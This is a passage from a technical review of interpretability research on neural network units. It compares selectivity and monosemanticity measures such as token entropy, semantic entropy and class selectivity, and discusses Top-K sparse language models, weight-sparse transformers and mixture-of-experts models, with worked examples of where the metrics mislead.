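In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) examined whether features stored in overlapping directions are easier to forget. They created artificial data from 50 known features. A fixed random network turned each combination of features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned it to one of 25 classes. The network they trained had to compress each signal into nine numbers in one setting and five in another before classifying it.

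Each task used its own set of features, and each set contained more features than the compressed layer had dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. The network was also trained on stored examples from earlier tasks, a method called replay, which the SDMLP doesn't use.

To follow a feature through training, Wasilewski and colleagues presented it alone and recorded the resulting activations as a vector wᵢ. They defined the feature's strength as the length of this vector, R = |wᵢ|, and its superposition as

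S = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wⱼ·wᵢ/|wᵢ|)².

This adds up how much every other feature extends along the direction of feature i. For example, if two features have vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first has a strength of 1 and a superposition of 0.6², or 0.36.

They then fitted an equation that predicts how fast a feature gains or loses strength from its current strength, its superposition and the time since it first appeared. Weak features with a lot of overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features kept their strength much better, even when they overlapped heavily with others. Rarer features had more overlap, but this did not always make the network forget them. Overlap dipped when a new task began, then rose again.

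The fitted coefficients varied between runs, but the main effects kept the same sign. Strength is also only a proxy for memory, and Wasilewski and colleagues did not establish how closely a loss of strength corresponds to a loss of accuracy. In addition, S depends on the lengths of the other vectors. If every vector doubles in length, S quadruples even though the angles stay the same. Some of the rise in measured overlap during training may therefore reflect stronger features rather than more crowded directions.

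Their results agree with those of Bricken and colleagues that sharing can make earlier learning more vulnerable. But they conflict with the idea that more sharing always means more forgetting, because strength changes the effect of overlap. Class entropy based on wins ignores strength. Weighting the counts by activation would help to show whether the SDMLP forgets weakly represented classes first.

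The two experiments also involve different kinds of sharing. In the artificial data, tasks share no features, so their features overlap only because the network has too few dimensions. CIFAR-10 classes share features such as fur, so high unit entropy and high superposition need not occur together.

Feature strength may also work differently in a Top-K layer. Masking gives the winners larger activations than subtraction does, yet the masked SDMLP forgot more. This doesn't refute the finding that strong features last longer, because larger activations also make the winners' output weights change faster. One could separate these effects by lowering the masked network's learning rate until its weights change about as fast as the standard SDMLP's, then comparing the two networks' entropy and forgetting.

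## Entropy over words, and other measures of selectivity

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so it is easy to count how often a unit is active for each. Text has no such list of labels, so *TopK Language Models*, which brings Top-K competition into language models, calculates two entropies for each unit: one over the tokens that activate it, and one over how similar those tokens are to one another.

The models in *TopK Language Models* are transformers with up to 24 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In all but the last two layers, only the 64 most active of 1,024 or 2,048 units stay on for each token. The competition starts gradually, as in the SDMLP, with losing units fading out over the first 20% of training.

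### Token entropy

Let h(i) be a unit's activation at position i in a long text. The share of the unit's activation that falls on token d is

p(d) = Σ h(i) over positions where the token is d / Σ h(i) over all positions,

and the token entropy is

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d).

Entropy over words is the activation-weighted version of class entropy, with tokens as the classes. Each token's share of a unit's total activation makes sense only if the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU but not in a transformer's hidden states in general.

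The researchers describe the numerator as an average response to the token, but they divide by the length of the whole text rather than by the token's count, so common tokens count for more. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every "the" and every "frog" and 0 on all other tokens, and "the" is 5,000 times as common as "frog". Its token entropy is about 0.002 nats, almost the same as if it responded only to "the". Dividing by each token's own count would give 0.693 nats.

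In the 24-layer models without Top-K, average token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, dropped sharply between layers 5 and 7, and then climbed back to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the Top-K models it stayed between 6 and 7, with lower values in the wider model, then rose in the final two layers, which have no Top-K. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. If the values are in nats, 6 to 7 corresponds to roughly 400 to 1,100 effective tokens and 9.4 to about 12,000. If they are in bits, the figures are 64 to 128 tokens and about 680.

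Top-K would lower token entropy even if it assigned tokens to units without regard to meaning. Suppose all 32,000 tokens are equally common and each activates its own fixed, random set of 64 units. In a layer of 2,048 units, each unit then responds to about 1,000 tokens and has an entropy of 6.9 nats, against 10.4 for a unit that responds to every token. In a layer of 1,024 units, each unit's entropy is 7.6 nats. Real tokens differ in frequency and their activations depend on context, so these numbers aren't predictions for a real model. But they show that the drop under Top-K and the lower entropy of the wider model could both arise without coherent specialisation.

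Networks with random weights give more direct evidence of this problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. They calculated each latent's token entropy from the texts that activated it most strongly. Latents tended to have lower token entropy in the random copies, which had learned nothing, than in the trained models. Entropy was high only when the researchers gave each token a new random input vector at each occurrence. A random network still preserves information about which token it received, so a latent can respond to a single token.

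In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues expected this, because later layers should represent more abstract features that many different words can express. Higher token entropy may therefore mean that a unit's features are more abstract.

Token entropy depends on how many tokens a unit responds to, regardless of whether they have anything in common. A unit that responds equally to 1,000 equally common verbs has a token entropy of 6.9 nats, while one that responds only to "frog" and "mortgage" has 0.693 nats. By this measure the second unit looks ten times as selective, even though it is polysemantic and the first may be monosemantic.

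Token entropy also treats every use of a word as the same, so it is 0 for the "bank" unit described earlier, despite the word's two senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested how often this matters, using 407 words with several meanings. In all nine language models it examined, the same word used in two senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same sense. Fewer than 1% of neurons separated the senses clearly, with average activations at least two standard deviations apart. Counting by token therefore matches what many units respond to, but it gives no information about meaning.

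### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is meant to address this. It starts with the tokens whose average activation for the unit exceeds a high threshold. Each token has an embedding, the vector with which the model represents it, and the cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the tokens are. Every pair of selected tokens receives a weight equal to the product of their frequencies, f(d)·f(d′). The researchers sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by cosine and calculate

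H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of the total weight in bin b.

Average semantic entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 bits in the models without Top-K and 3.0 to 3.7 bits in the Top-K models. This is equivalent to about 20 equally filled bins without Top-K and 8 to 13 with it. Entropy was again lowest in the wider model and rose sharply in the last two layers.

Semantic entropy measures how much the similarities vary, whereas coherence depends on how high they are. Suppose a unit responds to ten equally common, unrelated words, and every pair has a cosine close enough to 0.05 to fall in the same bin. As written, the formula also pairs each word with itself, which puts a tenth of the weight in the bin for a cosine of 1. The unit's semantic entropy is then only 0.47 bits. If another unit responds to ten verbs whose cosines lie between 0.3 and 0.6, with all 45 pairs in different bins, its semantic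 entropy is 5.4 bits, although its words are much more closely related.

This is a realistic worry, because nearly all pairs of unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors with 2,048 coordinates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Real embeddings are not random, but a list of unrelated words could easily have more uniform similarities than a list of related ones.

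Short lists also score low. A unit with two equally common words has a semantic entropy of 1 bit whether the words are "frog" and "toad" or "frog" and "mortgage". With five words, there are only ten pairs to spread over the bins. If one word is far more common than the rest, its pairing with itself can dominate the distribution. Since Top-K may well shorten the list of words that excite a unit, it could lower semantic entropy without making the list more coherent. It would help to report the number of selected tokens next to each score, and to compare the score with that of a random list of the same length and similar frequencies.

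### Steering with low-entropy units

The researchers also tested the causal effects of some units with low semantic entropy by changing their activations. They labelled each unit by hand from the tokens that activated it most, then added a constant, typically between 5 and 30, to its activation at every position while the model continued the words "Once upon a time". Raising a "history" unit produced text about Romans and Greeks, and raising a "science" unit produced a story about scientists. Raising a "number" unit reduced the output to little more than a string of number words. Raising a "work" unit produced text about a power plant and its engines, which fits the label loosely.

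In these examples, some low-entropy units affect the output roughly as their labels suggest. But without a comparison with high-entropy units, we can't tell whether semantic entropy picks out such units better than chance. To test this, one could steer with units from the whole range of entropies, at similar strengths, and have readers who don't know the entropies judge how well the output fits each label.

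Because these units are part of the language model itself, the researchers could also follow one of them through training without matching it to a counterpart in another network. Up to about 1,000 training steps, the "work" unit responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers. Later, the unit with the same index did so in nearly every layer.

Competition made the models worse at predicting text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. At a width of 2,048 and 24 layers, it was 11.63 with Top-K and 9.33 without. The wide Top-K model was about as good as an ordinary model of half its width, which had a perplexity of 11.76. On the easier set of ARC science questions, the wide model's accuracy fell from 64.1% without Top-K to 32.6% with it, and guessing would give about 25%. The researchers nonetheless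 describe its accuracy on standard tests as competitive, with differences of just a few points.

### Averaging similarity

If coherence depends on how similar a unit's inputs are, the obvious remedy is to average the similarities. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for images. Its MonoSemanticity score is, in effect,

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

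where aₙ is the unit's activation for image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine between embeddings of images n and m from a separate image network. The sums run over pairs of different images. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores of up to 1 for rarely active units only make sense if one divides by the total weight.) By this measure, ten unrelated words would score about 0.05 and the ten verbs perhaps 0.45, which is the right order.

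People mostly agree with the score. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, participants chose the more coherent of two sets of images. Each set contained the images that most strongly activated one unit. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

An average similarity can also hide the difference between two tight groups of images and one loose group. Suppose a unit responds equally to koalas and to ice hockey, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. Its score is about 0.5, the same as that of a unit whose images all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. The spread that semantic entropy measures would distinguish these two units.

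The score also depends on the network that supplies the embeddings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* avoids this by calling two inputs similar if they activate many of the same latents and few different ones, but the result then depends on how well the autoencoder's other latents describe the inputs.

In language models, one can measure selectivity without running any inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a unit's output weights to calculate how much the unit raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. It then takes the kurtosis of these numbers, which is high when a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. Units that earlier work had found to represent a single concept had high kurtosis, with the median one ranking at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen units in Llama-2-7B and at the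 95th in OLMo-7B. Like token entropy, however, kurtosis doesn't take into account whether the tokens are related in meaning, so it can be just as high for a unit that singles out "frog" and "mortgage" as for one that singles out "frog" and "toad".

These measures can't be checked against a firm standard, because nobody knows which features a real model has. In the toy models of *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, an autoencoder with less polysemantic latents must either reconstruct its input less accurately or use more active latents. The paper proposes that a good measure should at least show the same trade-off in real autoencoders. Most of the widely used measures it examined did not.

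### Ratios and indices

When the features are known, a simple ratio is enough. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* presents each feature alone at full strength and divides the unit's largest response by the sum of all its positive responses:

r = max h(Fⱼ) / Σ max(0, h(Fⱼ)).

Here h(Fⱼ) is the unit's activation for feature j. The ratio r is 1 for a unit that responds to one feature and 1/n for a unit that responds equally to n of them. The researchers usually call a unit monosemantic if r is above 0.999, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. In one network with 512 features and 1,024 units, 503 features had one such unit and five had two. The other four had units with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. The ratio does not account for how often each feature occurs or how the unit responds to several features at once.

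The class selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). Leavitt and Morcos later used it in training. If the responses in r are class averages, the two measures always rank units in the same order, because both depend only on how the response to the preferred class compares with the total response to the others.

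The index becomes less sensitive to sharing as the number of classes grows. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else scores 0.80 with ten classes but 0.998 with a thousand, because b, the average response to the other classes, is then the mean of 998 zeros and one large response. This may partly explain a result of Gale and colleagues, who examined 2,239 units in one layer of AlexNet, which has a thousand classes. The index was above 0.9 for 1,487 units, but only 14 units had more than 90% of the 60 images that activated them most strongly in a single class.

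Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count classes instead. They take the N images that activate a unit most strongly, usually up to 100, and find M, the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the activation. Their index is (N − M)/(N − 1). For N = 100, a unit split between two classes scores 0.99, only slightly below the score of 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They also leave out images that produce less than 70% of the unit's maximum activation, so a second use that only activates the unit below that level is not counted.

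Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which Amjad and colleagues introduced, measures how much one class changes the unit's behaviour. For a unit that is either on or off, let q be the fraction of all inputs that activate it and a the fraction of inputs from one class that do. The measure is the largest value over classes of

a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

Kullback–Leibler selectivity considers only a unit's most distinctive class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for every frog and nothing else scores ln 10, or 2.303 nats. A unit that is active for everything except frogs gets the same score, because its inactivity identifies frogs just as reliably. Class entropy is 0 for the first unit and 2.197 nats for the second. Mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler expression over all classes,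 so it includes information about several classes.

### Three units, three rankings

The table compares three imaginary units in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The faint unit is active for 20% of frogs and 1% of the images in every other class. The double unit is active for all frogs and all trucks. The loose unit is active for 90% of frogs and 20% of the images in every other class. Each unit's activation is 1 whenever it is active.

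| Unit | Class selectivity index | Class entropy (nats) | Kullback–Leibler selectivity (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| Double | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Loose | 0.64 | 2.10 | 0.88 |

The faint unit is the most selective of the three by the class selectivity index, second by class entropy and last by Kullback–Leibler selectivity. It responds much more to frogs than to any other single class, which raises the index, but the other nine classes together supply 31% of its activations, which raises its entropy. Its Kullback–Leibler selectivity is low because it misses most frogs, so the presence of a frog changes its behaviour very little. The double unit ranks first on two of the three measures even though it is plainly shared.

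Measures of selectivity also give different results on real units. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common tests of face selectivity to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One test, which requires a unit's response to faces to be about twice its response to other things, selected up to 20% of the units in a layer. The other three selected at most 3%.

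### Selectivity and importance

A selective unit may still matter little to the network. Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss changed. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Their selectivity index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, but they found similar results with mutual information.

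Amjad and colleagues found much the same when they ranked all the units of a network together. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, silencing the more selective units did more damage. Both results can hold because layers differ in their typical selectivity and in how many of their units duplicate one another. Deeper layers tend to have more selective units but also more duplicates, so silencing one may do little damage. Comparing selectivity within a layer is therefore safer than comparing it between layers.

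Silencing a unit is a limited test because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, it shows only what happens to a network that has already learned to work with that unit. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training instead.

### Testing selectivity against chance

Knauer and Rodner derived formulas for the scores expected by chance instead of shuffling labels. For each concept, they rank all N units by mutual information with that concept. If t is the fraction of units that score at least as high as a given unit, that unit's surprisal for the concept is −ln t. The unit's selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts.

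If units and concepts are unrelated, t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of a selectivity of at least s is then (1 − s)^(C−1). Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of this probability and t, and multiply it by 2NC to correct for having searched every unit and concept with two measures.

The correction makes the surprisal half of the test redundant, because surprisal can never be significant. The smallest possible t is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner recognise this when they write that selectivity effectively decides the result. TabPFN, the network they searched, has 2,304 units in its 12 layers. With 20 concepts, a unit would need a selectivity above about 0.53 to reach the usual 5% level. The two pairs that passed had selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62, and the two that failed had 0.53 and 0.30.

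The test also has the odd requirement that a specialist rank near the bottom for most concepts outside its specialty. Suppose a unit ranks first for one of 20 concepts, which gives it a surprisal of 7.74, and has ordinary ranks for the other 19. By chance, each of those adds about 1 to the sum, so the unit's selectivity is only about 0.29 and it fails. The formulas also assume that scores are independent across units and concepts. Knauer and Rodner note that this ignores the structure of the network and the hierarchy of diagnosis codes.

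*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) relies on repeated measurement instead of such assumptions. It studies how a language model for code responds to elements of Python, such as the for loop. One set of generated prompts contains "for" as the start of a loop, and another contains it in some other role, such as inside a comment. The difference between a unit's average activations on the two sets measures its response to the loop separately from its response to the word. Wilam divides this difference by the standard deviation of the unit's activations on ordinary code at the same kind of position.

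He generates the prompts twice with different surroundings and uses the difference between the two results to estimate the noise. He also shuffles the labels of the two sets and interprets the results only if the real response exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. He then repeats the measurement on the same network with random weights, a comparison that Heap and colleagues found revealing for token entropy.

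This procedure identifies which units respond to one concept, so a unit on the list for loops may also be on many other lists. Comparing the lists shows which units are shared. Each list contains the 5% of units with the largest responses, so two random lists would share 5% of their members on average. A much larger overlap would mean that two concepts share more units than chance predicts, but it would not show whether the concepts are related.

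## Language models trained with sparse units

Entropy and similar scores reduce a unit's responses to a number, but interpreting a network requires knowing what each unit responds to. If competition makes units specialise, people should be able to describe the units of a language model trained with competition from the start. The Top-K language models discussed earlier had lower unit entropies than ordinary ones, but this did not show that their units were easier to describe. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested descriptions of units directly in *Sparse Transformer* (2026).

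### The Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer is a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a block of hidden units then processes each token separately. The units in this block compete to stay active. The main version has 8,192 units per layer, and only the eight most active stay on for each token, so an average unit is active for about one token in a thousand.

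To limit dead units, Korznikov and colleagues checked the network every 1,000 training steps and gave new random weights to any unit active for fewer than five tokens in a million. At the end of training, 3.5% of the main model's units were dead, compared with 22.9% in a version with twice as many units per layer and the same number of winners.

They then chose 100 units at random and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each one from the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini classified 20 new passages, ten in which the unit was active and ten in which it was inactive. The explanation score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

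The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model (one without Top-K) with 1,024 units per layer predicted text about equally well but scored 0.605. A dense model with 8,192 units per layer scored 0.667, so the extra width explains little of the sparse model's advantage. Measured from the level of guessing, the sparse model's score is more than three times the smaller dense model's.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a unit has only one role. Suppose a unit responds equally to two unrelated features, and its description mentions only one. GPT-4o-mini would miss half of the active passages but could still recognise all the silent ones, for a score of 0.75. If the description mentioned both features, the score could be 1.

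The test also gives most weight to strong responses, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled active passages in proportion to the unit's activation. They examined 20 more randomly chosen units by hand, and each had a recognisable main concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Weaker responses match these concepts less consistently. One unit responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a surprise, as when the characters see something strange: a dead bird. It also responds, at about a tenth of its maximum activation, to words like "that" and "it" in sentences that reveal nothing surprising.

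These results seem to conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found polysemantic units even in language models with one active unit at a time. The simple stories used for training may explain the difference. With a small vocabulary and 8,192 units per layer, the Sparse Transformer may have enough units for most of the features it needs. Training the same design on ordinary text would show how much its readability depends on using simple stories.

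### Small circuits

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits, small sets of units that are sufficient for a particular prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They silenced every hidden unit outside a chosen set and enlarged the set until the probability recovered to about 95% of its original value, which took eleven units. Some of these respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to hungry characters, and several in the later layers promote "eat". When they set the hunger unit to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

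The search was repeated for 15 other prompts. Of the 16 prompts, 15 had a sufficient circuit of at most 50 units, and the median size was 12. But a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three units could reproduce the prediction, yet silencing them left the word with 90% of its original probability, so other units must be able to produce the same answer.

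Ordinary language models can have small circuits too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 hidden units were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their dense models, so it is unclear how much of the small size of their Top-K models' circuits is due to Top-K and how much is due to simple stories and easy predictions.

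### Making up for sparsity with width

To measure what competition costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with between 256 and 16,384 units per layer. Each had 8, 16, 32 or 64 winners per token, or no limit. A simple formula fits the models' losses well:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015),

where M is the number of units per layer divided by 256 and k is the number of winners. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving the number of winners raises it by about 1%. A layer that goes from 64 winners to 8 therefore needs about 2.3 times as many units to keep the same loss.

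Going from no limit to eight winners takes more computation. The main sparse model has eight times as many units as the dense model with about the same loss. Only eight units contribute to the output for each token, but the layer has to score all 8,192 to find them. By a simple count, the sparse model's hidden blocks need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that moderate extra width could make larger sparse models practical. But extra width may help less than the formula predicts, because the formula comes from small models trained on very simple text, and the widest layers with the fewest winners had the most dead units.

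### Compressing a sparse layer

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to study what happens when fewer units have to do the work of many specialised ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 units to produce the same output from the same input as the sparse hidden block in the model's middle layer, a procedure called distillation. The dense block had no Top-K rule and was trained only to match the sparse block's output, not to predict text. After 50,000 training steps, its normalised squared error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

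To find out which dense units had taken over the role of a sparse unit, they averaged each dense unit's activation over the tokens for which the sparse unit was active. They then scaled these averages to add up to 1, so averages of 6, 3 and 1 would become shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of a sparse unit's total, and each dense unit drew 80% of its own total from about 150 sparse units.

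The second number largely follows from the first. If each of the 8,192 sparse units is linked to 20 dense units, there are 163,840 links, an average of 160 per dense unit. The more informative result is that each sparse unit's role is concentrated in about 2% of the dense block.

One dense unit illustrates this sharing. Of the four sparse units that contribute most to it, one responds to "own" and promotes body parts, another responds to "they" and promotes verbs, a third responds to "together" and promotes the words "again" and "in", and the fourth responds to "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

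The weights of the dense units also look partly like mixtures. For each dense unit, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the sparse units according to their shares. The result typically had a cosine of 0.60 with the dense unit's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the shares. However, a cosine of 0.60 means the average accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the dense unit's weights.

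The experiment is good evidence that compression can turn specialised units into polysemantic ones. Earlier demonstrations used artificial features, while these specialised units came from training on text. The result also fits the explanation that features share units when a layer has too few units to give each feature its own.

The exact links are less certain because they come from averages. Eight sparse units are active for each token, so a dense unit that copies only one of them will seem linked to the other seven as well. This may also explain why sparse units that were often active together had similar sets of dense units. Their averages are taken over many of the same tokens, so the averages will be similar even if different dense units copy each sparse unit. In the toy models, by contrast, features that never occurred together tended to overlap. A better test would be to silence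 one dense unit at a time and see which sparse units' contributions disappear from the output.

### What the copy can show about dense models

It is much harder to draw conclusions about language models that were dense from the start. The researchers trained the copy to reproduce the work of 8,192 specialised units, but an ordinary model has no such target and may learn fewer features or different ones.

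The copy also lacks competition, so compression is not the only difference between the two blocks. The dense language model had 8,192 units per layer, as many as the sparse model, but its explanation score was only 0.667. Units can therefore be hard to describe even without compression, perhaps because nothing pushes features to align with individual units. Training a dense copy with 8,192 units would help separate the effects of removing competition and reducing width.

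Other studies suggest that the units of ordinary models are more useful than the copy's mixed units imply. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with its hidden units as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that units are polysemantic over their broad range of activation, but that their strongest activations can be as monosemantic as the latents of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the specialised units in trained networks responded mainly to one cluster of inputs. It counts a unit as monosemantic if more than half of its total squared activation comes from its own cluster, so nearly half can still come from other inputs.

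### Softer competition

The Sparse Transformer follows earlier attempts to make units readable by letting them compete. In *DISCOVER* (2023), Panousis and Chatzis used stochastic local winner-take-all in image networks, which picks each block's winner at random but gives better odds to units with higher scores. Their networks classified images about as well as ordinary ones or better. With large blocks, only about 4% of the units were active for an image. They used a model trained on images and text to label the active units with words, but a label that fits a unit's main role can still leave out its other roles.

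*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced SoLU, an activation function that weakens losing units without setting them to zero. It multiplies each unit's score by a fraction, which is e raised to that score divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the units. Suppose a layer has eight units. If one unit scores 4 and the others score 0, that unit's activation is 3.5. If four units score 2 and the others score 0, those four each have an activation of 0.44. The two patterns of scores have the same overall length, but after SoLU the pattern concentrated in one unit is about four times as long as the other. This encourages the network to give each feature its own unit.

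In blind tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60% of units with SoLU, compared with 35% in ordinary models. But Elhage and colleagues found signs that SoLU hid some features spread over several units. The next step in the network, layer normalisation, rescales the whole layer's activity to a standard size. If a spread-out feature is the main thing present, this step restores most of the strength that SoLU took away. The units look inactive because their activations are small, but together they still carry the feature to the rest of the network.

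Top-K prevents this problem because rescaling can't restore an activation of exactly zero. However, the winning units can still be polysemantic, and several of them can still represent a feature together.

### Competition only during training

Competition can also shape a network during training and then be removed. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small eight-layer models on TinyStories with extra weights, called gates. For each input, the gates score the hidden units and the parts of the attention step, and only the k highest-scoring ones stay on. The model also processes the same input with everything on, and training reduces the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers switch off the gates, which leaves a dense model with the usual design.

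Losing units can learn from an input here, unlike in the SDMLP, because the loss computed with every unit on trains them all. Their gates also receive gradients, which the method calculates by replacing the all-or-nothing choice with smooth weights. For scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and a k of 2, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.001, so the unit that narrowly lost, with a score of 0.6, can still improve its score.

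Ferrao and colleagues tested eight versions on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. The circuit for this task had 79 connections in an ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. The circuit did not shrink steadily as k fell. Perplexity rose by 13% to 22%, from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97.

The individual units improved less. In the one version the researchers tested for this, the average explanation score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 in the ordinary model. This score is the correlation between a unit's real activations and those that a language model predicts from a description, so it is not comparable with the Sparse Transformer's.

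Ferrao and colleagues also replaced the words that activated each unit and calculated the entropy of the substitutes that worked. This entropy was lower than in the ordinary model in five of the eight layers and higher in three. Its average over the layers fell only from 2.43 to 2.20, and one layer accounted for about four fifths of the net fall.

They conclude that their models became easier to interpret but less sparse overall. They base the conclusion about sparsity on an L1 norm, which adds up absolute values and so increases when the values grow in magnitude, even if the number of nonzero values stays the same.

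### Sparse weights

One can also limit how many connections each unit has, instead of limiting which units are active. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The models also include mild competition, usually keeping the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

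The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the task's loss low. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text.

The circuit for closing a string uses two hidden units and one attention head. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

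However, a readable circuit can contain shared units. This circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. When the researchers examined units from their circuits on the full range of training text, some but not all kept a single meaning. For harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions.

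In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether even single weights have describable roles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed simple rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. For a good rule, the first restoration recovers at least three quarters of the lost performance and the second at most one quarter.

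In one of the sparse models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had a rule that remained reliable after repeated checks on new text. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for a small dense model trained on general text. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the other weights may have roles that the rules could not express.

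One unit in a sparse model looks monosemantic because it responds mainly to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights matter in different cases, including numbers with one, two or three digits. Whether the unit has one role or several depends on whether we are interested in numbers in general or in their length.

### Units inside experts

Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of the network for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) concluded in *The Expert Strikes Back* that this makes their units specialise too. They tested how well a single unit could identify each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. The best unit in a mixture-of-experts model usually did better than the best unit in a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token.

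This comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also chose the best expert for each concept, so part of the advantage could come from having more units to choose from. However, a mixture-of-experts model also did better than a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. A unit that identifies one concept well may also have other roles that this test does not detect. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) likewise found more monosemantic representations in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, but only in toy models with synthetic data.

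Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found evidence of continued sharing in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They examined six models on nine groups of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. For each group, they listed the 6.25% of units in each layer that contributed most to the layer's output. On average, only 28% to 40% of the units on a group's list appeared on no other group's list, compared with about 60% expected if the lists were random.

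Some of this sharing is easy to explain, because several subjects appeared in two groups, one of multiple-choice questions and one of other text. A unit for medicine could reasonably be on both medical lists. Zhou and colleagues also attribute part of the overlap to common tokens. The units did have preferences, since two lists from different samples of the same group had 58% to 74% of their units in common, compared with 15% to 24% for lists from different groups. Routing therefore seems to encourage some specialisation, but many important units still serve several kinds of text. The lists alone can't show how many of those units are polysemantic.

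### Does specialisation hold a model back?

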